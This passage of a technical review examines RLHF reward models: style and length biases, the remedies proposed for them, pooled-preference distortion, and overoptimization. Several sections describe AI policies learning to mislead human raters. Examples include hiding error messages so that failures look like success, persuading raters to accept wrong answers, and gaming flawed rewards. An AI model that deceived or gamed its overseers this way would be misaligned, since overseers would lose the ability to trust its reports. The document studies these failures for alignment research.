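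The Llama 4 episode showed how much a developer could gain by tuning a model to such votes. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place score on LMArena. The score came from an experimental version optimized for conversation, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. People could only download a different version, which later ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customization clearer. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole drop. LMArena also let developers test variants privately and publish only the scores they chose, which can raise a model's rank by luck.

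Voters sometimes prefer the plainer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much Markdown. These votes test whether a reward model can predict people's choices when style favors the other answer.

### What the remedies remove

A rubric asks raters about specific criteria instead of a single overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers a separate question about factual errors, but a confident tone still swayed their answers. In another test, one answer in each pair had been written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression had affected their answers on individual criteria. Hosking and colleagues expect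 precise instructions, examples and trained raters to reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The gap between crowdworkers and researchers suggests that expertise helps raters find errors, but it may not remove a preference for style. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that they penalized factual errors less than being too short or ungrammatical. Neither experiment tests whether training on expert labels produces a less wordy or less assertive policy.

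Developers can also correct for length directly. Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward. On RLCD this cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, training failed to raise the reward. They also tried balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter and won 57% of the time. On RLCD it barely reduced the reward model's correlation with length, from 0.67 to 0.62.

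A length penalty that succeeds in shortening answers can create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on free-form factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. RLHF without the penalty had left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to increase its reward by expressing more confidence once longer answers no longer did so, since cutting words discourages hedging. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

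A proof establishes that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has shifted to another feature, because the trained policy writes different answers. A developer therefore has to measure several features in the policy's own output. None of the 30 published remedies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual training pairs by taking pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature and adding the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the winner. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

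| Feature | Models' preference for it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The method clearly helped with jargon and vagueness. The models still preferred padded answers about 45% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the improvement in their agreement with people on length could be due to chance. The method also worked against the models' preference for lists, which people shared.

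Ferrara and colleagues' remedy estimates the bias θ during training and keeps it out of the policy. It removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused on MultiPref. An older correction, R-DPO, removed 77% to 89% but overshot, so that on pairs that differed in length, the policy favored the shorter answer more than the raters did. At its published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown to 70%. The newer method avoids this only for features the developer names in advance.

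### What the biases mean for outer alignment

These biases count against RLHF on outer alignment only to the extent that they are unwanted. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may be more complete. A 73% win rate for long answers is therefore an upper estimate of the harm, and removing the policy's preference for length entirely would also be a mistake.

Developers cannot tell from the labels how far to correct a bias that raters share. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice, which the developer has to make by setting a target or by keeping the starting model's tendencies. Correcting a shared bias requires developers to write down part of what they want, which RLHF was meant to spare them from doing.

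Padding is easier to fix than assertiveness, because people reject padding when they see it in isolation, and better training can bring the reward model closer to their judgment. Assertiveness is more serious because it makes raters less able to notice errors. Both faults can come from the reward itself, so neither is evidence of an inner alignment failure.

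## When raters approve answers they cannot check

Raters overlook errors in assertive answers, and a policy keeps the reward for any error they overlook. Critics of RLHF build a broader argument on this weakness:

1. Policy optimization rewards answers that raters would approve.
2. On some tasks raters cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so their approval depends on how an answer looks.
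3. On some of those tasks, a wrong answer looks better than any right answer the policy can produce.
4. On those tasks, the best policy for the objective therefore gives the wrong answer.

Few people dispute that RLHF rewards approval. A model can win approval without being correct, for example by agreeing with the user. RLHF's defenders mostly argue that raters can tell when an answer is wrong, because judging an answer is easier than producing one and AI tools can help. Researchers also disagree about how often a wrong answer looks better than a correct one, since being right is often the simplest way to look right. Even if the objective favors approval over correctness, a trained model may or may not come to seek approval for its own sake.

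Reinforcement learning was the standard illustration of the outer alignment problem long before RLHF, because someone had to write a reward that captured the goal. Some critics argue that RLHF passes this job to raters, who may spend seconds on each judgment, and leaves open what the reward should be. Others think RLHF solves most of the outer alignment problem for behavior that people can supervise but doesn't help beyond that.

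### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the argument a mathematical form. The agent in their model sees everything relevant to its task, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. From that part the rater forms beliefs about what happened, and prefers the behavior with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and O(s) what the rater sees of it. RLHF then learns the value

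G_obs(s) = E[ G(s′) ], averaged over the events s′ that the rater thinks could lie behind O(s)

Two courses of events that look the same get the same score, however much they differ in value. Write J(π) for a policy's average true value and J_obs(π) for its average value as the rater perceives it. The difference between them is

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's behavior and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. The left side is then larger for the selected policy, so it must have either more overestimation or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one occurs whenever the selected policy is not truly optimal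 and the truly optimal policy is not one that RLHF would select. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

One example from Lang and colleagues shows both failures. An agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install a second program, or try to install it with error messages switched off. Success brings the total value to 11, and stopping leaves it at 1. A failed attempt that appears in the log brings it to −4, and a hidden one to −5, because the user wants to know about failures. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failed attempt. The table applies their formulas to two of the settings they tested. In the first, the attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and a rater who sees no mention of the second program puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the second, the attempt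 succeeds 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| Agent's choice | True value, first setting | Perceived value, first setting | True value, second setting | Perceived value, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the agent should try openly, but hiding errors looks better to the rater unless the rater's suspicion exceeds 83%. In the second setting, the attempt will probably fail and the agent should stop. But a suspicious rater takes a silent log as a sign of concealed failure, so the agent scores best by making a bad attempt in plain view. In another example, the agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove to a skeptical rater that it did the work. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace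 hidden errors with wasted effort.

This analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which would weaken the incentive to favor the choice with the higher perceived value but not reverse it. Lang and colleagues also extend their result to DPO.

One possible remedy is for the learning algorithm to account for what the rater cannot see. When Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact beliefs of simulated raters, it found the best policy in three of four cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. To use this method, developers would have to know what real raters believe, and even that may not be enough. In the example above, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The algorithm can infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the rater's choices, so it can still learn to reward switching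 the messages off.

### An experiment with hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness. On the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, and reading all of it would take about 15 minutes. On the second task, ten university students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

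For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies on two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded any program passing the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between students.

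| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Lower effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training.

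Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with flawed rewards.

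In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer. When they repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

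They then reran the Arena-reward setting with the full passage available to both models, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models on the other two settings. In the programming task, the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

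According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real raters cannot always read long reference texts either. This is a reasonable defense of a reward model that doesn't see the passage, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid hiding it. A policy that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing, so the question-answering figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

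The rerun suggests that training can greatly improve accuracy when the policy can answer correctly and the reward model can check its answers. It doesn't show whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers harder to spot than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how much standard RLHF brings it out.

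### Whether judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defends the plan that OpenAI was following when he worked there. He argues mainly that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

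That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If, for illustration, each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62% of them. Agreement also measures consistency rather than correctness, since two committees can overlook the same flaw.

Leike himself names several exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in them, and low-quality products often flood that market, much as the critics would expect. He warns that work designed to fool a reviewer may be far harder to judge than ordinary work. If reviewers cannot safely run code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He also expects models to learn to fool their raters at some point.

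The warning about work designed to fool reviewers matters most for RLHF, because policy optimization searches for whatever scores highest. Raters who judge ordinary answers well may do worse on the answers it finds. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, for example, students misjudged 31% of the model's programs before it was trained with RLHF and 46% afterwards.

Leike's plan aims for models aligned well enough to help with alignment research, which is a narrower goal than aligning every future system. People would discard any work they could not verify, even though this would lose some correct work. In comparison labeling, by contrast, a rater who can verify neither answer usually still has to choose one, and the label then rewards whatever made that answer look better.

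### Giving raters help

Leike's other reason for optimism is that AI systems can help raters find flaws. He reports that in an OpenAI experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022), people given model-written critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. The task was not hard for people, and the model was no better at it than they were, so he suggests that the raters may not have been very careful. Saunders and colleagues also measured how many flaws a model could recognize in its own answers but did not mention in its critiques. This gap was small but did not shrink in larger models, which worried Leike.

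In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real programming requests. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write comments on errors in code, and compared its comments with reviews by contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

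These results support both sides. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that raters had marked as flawless during their ordinary work. Most of these errors were on tasks that didn't involve code. The contractors who reviewed code had five times as long as Wen and colleagues' students, so extra time alone is unlikely to solve the problem. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

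CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Compared with the model alone, they reported fewer nonexistent bugs and caught about as many real ones. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that they mainly filtered out false alarms. They may therefore miss bugs that the model overlooks.

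Training a critic raises the same problem, because OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF and someone had to judge its critiques. Planting bugs in the code made this easier, since the contractors already knew what a good critique should mention. On code without planted bugs, they agreed less about which critique was better, and training on those judgments produced worse critics. Planting bugs therefore helps with flaws that people know how to plant, but less with errors that no rater understands.

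McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of reviews, not the behavior of a policy trained on labels from raters assisted by a critic. Training would reward such a policy for answers whose errors both the raters and the critic miss. A direct test would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with assisted raters and full passages, and measure whether people still accept more wrong answers after training.

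## What a reward model learns from the labels

The reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so its scores depend on both the raters' choices and how the model generalizes from them.

### What the labels fix and leave open

Developers usually build the reward model by adding a layer that outputs a score to the supervised fine-tuned model, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. The labels determine how far apart the scores for a given prompt are, but not how high they are overall, which can vary from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 2 on a medical question may therefore be worse than one that scores 1 on a recipe. This does not harm policy optimization, but it means that a developer cannot choose a score below which the model should withhold its answer.

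The coarse quality labels that Fang and colleagues add can determine the level of the scores. In their model, an answer's score follows a bell curve, and two labels record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. For example, if an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, the curve must be centered at the high bar, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the bars. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the level came from those models rather than from people.

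The labels also don't determine how the reward model scores answers unlike those the raters compared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human raters, so every pair had a known correct ranking. A reward model trained on answers from a public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked 66% of the policy's pairs correctly and 63% of the dataset's. Since training changes what the policy writes, labels collected at the start gradually become less relevant.

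### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks their favorite. A wins 60% of the labels, so the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap would be the same if the 60% had the strong preference and the 40% the slight one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood. They prove that, with unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others.

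With two answers, the Borda count follows the majority, but adding a third can change the outcome. If the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%, so the reward model ranks B above A even though nobody has changed their mind about either. C could be a slightly worse version of B, so an answer can gain from having a near-copy among the candidates. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first again.

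Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

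Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, so pooling does no damage in that case. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about other advice. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they acknowledge that average value may not always be the right standard. The Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight, and they note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

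### How far the outcome can fall short of average welfare

Real raters don't always pick their favorite, and how often they pick it partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. If people who slightly prefer A pick it 62% of the time, and people who strongly prefer B pick B 95% of the time, A's share in the example above falls from 60% to 39% and B ranks higher. But very strong preferences are hard to tell apart this way, because someone who already picks B 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if their preference grows much stronger.

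Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare this can cost. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability σ(k · (u(A) − u(B))), where u is the person's value for an answer and k is how sharply choices follow values. (They write β for k, which has nothing to do with the optimization pressure η.) Distortion is the highest average value that any policy could achieve, divided by the average value that a method's policy achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. If each person supplies one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

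(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number. The table applies both formulas.

| Sharpness k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

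An example modeled on their proof shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k is 5, and 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out almost even. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but nothing in the labels shows which answer is special.

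A limit on KL divergence makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially in k. Suppose again that k is 5, and that nearly all labels compare A or B with a popular answer C, which the reference policy almost never writes. For 97% of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth nothing. For the other 3%, only B has any value. B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2%, so B gets a higher score than A. The KL limit keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to write C, so it settles on B, which is worth 0.03 on average, instead of A, which is worth 0.19. A would win 71% of direct comparisons with B, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to reverse the ranking.

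This construction requires the answers people compared to differ greatly from those the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the two match. The risk is therefore greater for public datasets, whose answers come from many models, than for labels on answers from a developer's own model.

They also show that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit. NLHF looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, without giving each answer a single score. DPO does no better than RLHF in their analysis, because the two have the same ideal solution.

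All of these figures describe worst cases. They show what developers cannot rule out from the labels alone, not how much welfare a typical population loses.

### Keeping the disagreement

One response is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models' inputs did not show which half a pair came from. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the models were trained on only the helpfulness labels, 77% with only the harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The method therefore detected that the inputs were missing information that affected the labels.

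They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. "Low end" means they scored each answer by the first percentile of its predicted range.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
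| Bell curve, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range gave slightly worse results until the researchers scored answers pessimistically. Pessimism makes sense when harmlessness should act as a veto. It is harder to defend for differences of taste, where it favors answers that nobody dislikes. The researchers also did not train a policy on the reward model.

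Other methods use information about the person. Fang and colleagues cite work that learns separate rewards for groups or individuals from demographics, group membership or other user details. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, skip the reward model and train one policy that adapts its answers to the groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, but developers have to name them in advance. With enough labels, the policy's distortion within every group is no higher than the bound NLHF achieves for the whole population. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

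A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring welfare with held-out ratings. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Both figures are far from the theoretical extremes, but taste in coffee may be a poor guide to disagreement about a chatbot's answers.

Grouping people helps only if group membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, no method can improve on the worst-case bound for pooled labels. Personalization also doesn't help with the problem of unchecked answers, because a reward fitted to one person still favors the errors that person would miss.

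### What accuracy tests measure

Researchers mostly test reward models on pairs of answers with a known winner and report how often the model scores the winner higher. RewardBench is the best-known such test, and a successor, RewardBench 2, came out in 2025. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares models on the original RewardBench and three other tests: the two parts of PPE, one based on human preferences and the other on whether answers are correct, and RMB, a broader collection of tasks. Most of the models it compares date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

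| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o acting as a judge | 86.7% | 67.1% | 57.6% | 73.8% |
| OPRM-Qwen2.5-32B, the paper's own method | 91.3% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |

The Skywork model leads on RewardBench but does little better than guessing on PPE's human preferences. The paper reports an average over all four tests and another that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination (test material in the training data). Low scores on human preferences also need careful interpretation, because people disagree with each other. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, even a model that predicted the split exactly would disagree with 30% of individual votes.

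In the same paper, adding labels of good, normal and bad raised average accuracy on the other three tests by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The small gain is unsurprising because accuracy depends on how responses are ranked, and these labels mainly set the level of their scores.

Even perfect accuracy would not guarantee good training. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is 100%, but the policy gains almost no reward by moving from the worst answer to the best. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, which is calculated over the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer.

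To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset. The sixth was ArmoRM itself with its scores squeezed together, which kept the ranking perfect but made the variance low. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that the variances could be compared.

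Training against the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the deliberately squeezed model, and six models are too few to establish a general relationship. But the experiment does show that accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model when its scores are nearly flat.

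Reward variance alone is also a poor guide. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains did not carry over to the gold reward because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one starting policy to another, which a single leaderboard cannot show. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n, where the developer draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This method depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice. In longer training runs, less accurate models also leave more room for the score to rise while quality falls.

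### Values inherited from the pretrained model

When the labels don't settle a score, the network's earlier training helps determine it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had used this method on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

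Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained language models gave these words before any preference training.

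Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical labels and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. In further runs, the two models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to become close. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One published pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but this may be because their training method was designed to preserve features of the original language model.

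These results show that two developers can give the same labels to two networks and get different rewards. They don't show how much this affects ordinary answers. The tests used single words. Raters usually compare whole paragraphs, so their choices probably constrain the scores of typical answers more tightly than the scores of single words. Christian and colleagues report that earlier tests with longer answers found similar patterns, but they did not train policies on their reward models.

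If the inherited leanings reach the policy, the KL penalty won't remove them. It pulls the policy toward the reference policy, which often comes from the same pretrained model as the reward model. The pretrained model can then influence the result through both the penalty and the reward. A developer who wants to know which scores come from the raters could train reward models from several base models on the same labels and look for answers on which their scores differ.

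## How optimizing against the reward model comes to lower quality

Policy optimization favors answers that the reward model scores highly, whether the answers are good or the reward model has overrated them. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward, which is the score that training raises, may keep rising while the gold reward, a separate score that stands for what the developer wants, starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

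### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve takes many judgments at every stage of training, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. The gold model then scored the policy's answers.

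They optimized in two ways: with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the answers it keeps follow a different distribution, and the standard formula for that distribution's KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

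reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold for very small d because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

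For best-of-n, the gain peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). The table shows an example with a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Picking the best of six answers yields 64% of the largest possible gain, and picking the best of 150 yields 96%, so stopping well before the peak sacrifices little with this method. It would take picking from 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning reaches large distances more easily because the KL divergence keeps growing during training, but it also needs a larger distance for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance, the two methods looked much more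 alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

Larger proxies gave better results. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was about the same for every proxy size, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew. In the best-of-n example, halving *b* would double the largest gain and move the peak from 6.25 to 25 nats. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, whereas training on the same labels four times made no difference.

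Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to show that more capable policies are no better at exploiting a reward model.

Adding a KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

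### Why the curve turns down

Random noise is the simplest explanation to try. Suppose the proxy reward is an answer's true quality plus noise of the same kind for every answer. Choosing high scores then means choosing partly for luck. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and average zero, an answer with proxy reward s has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

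With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The average gain is only half the gain in score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Noise like this can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in quality mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor length may keep rewarding it in answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra text no longer improves them.

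The decline could also come from rare but enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. They prove that under heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

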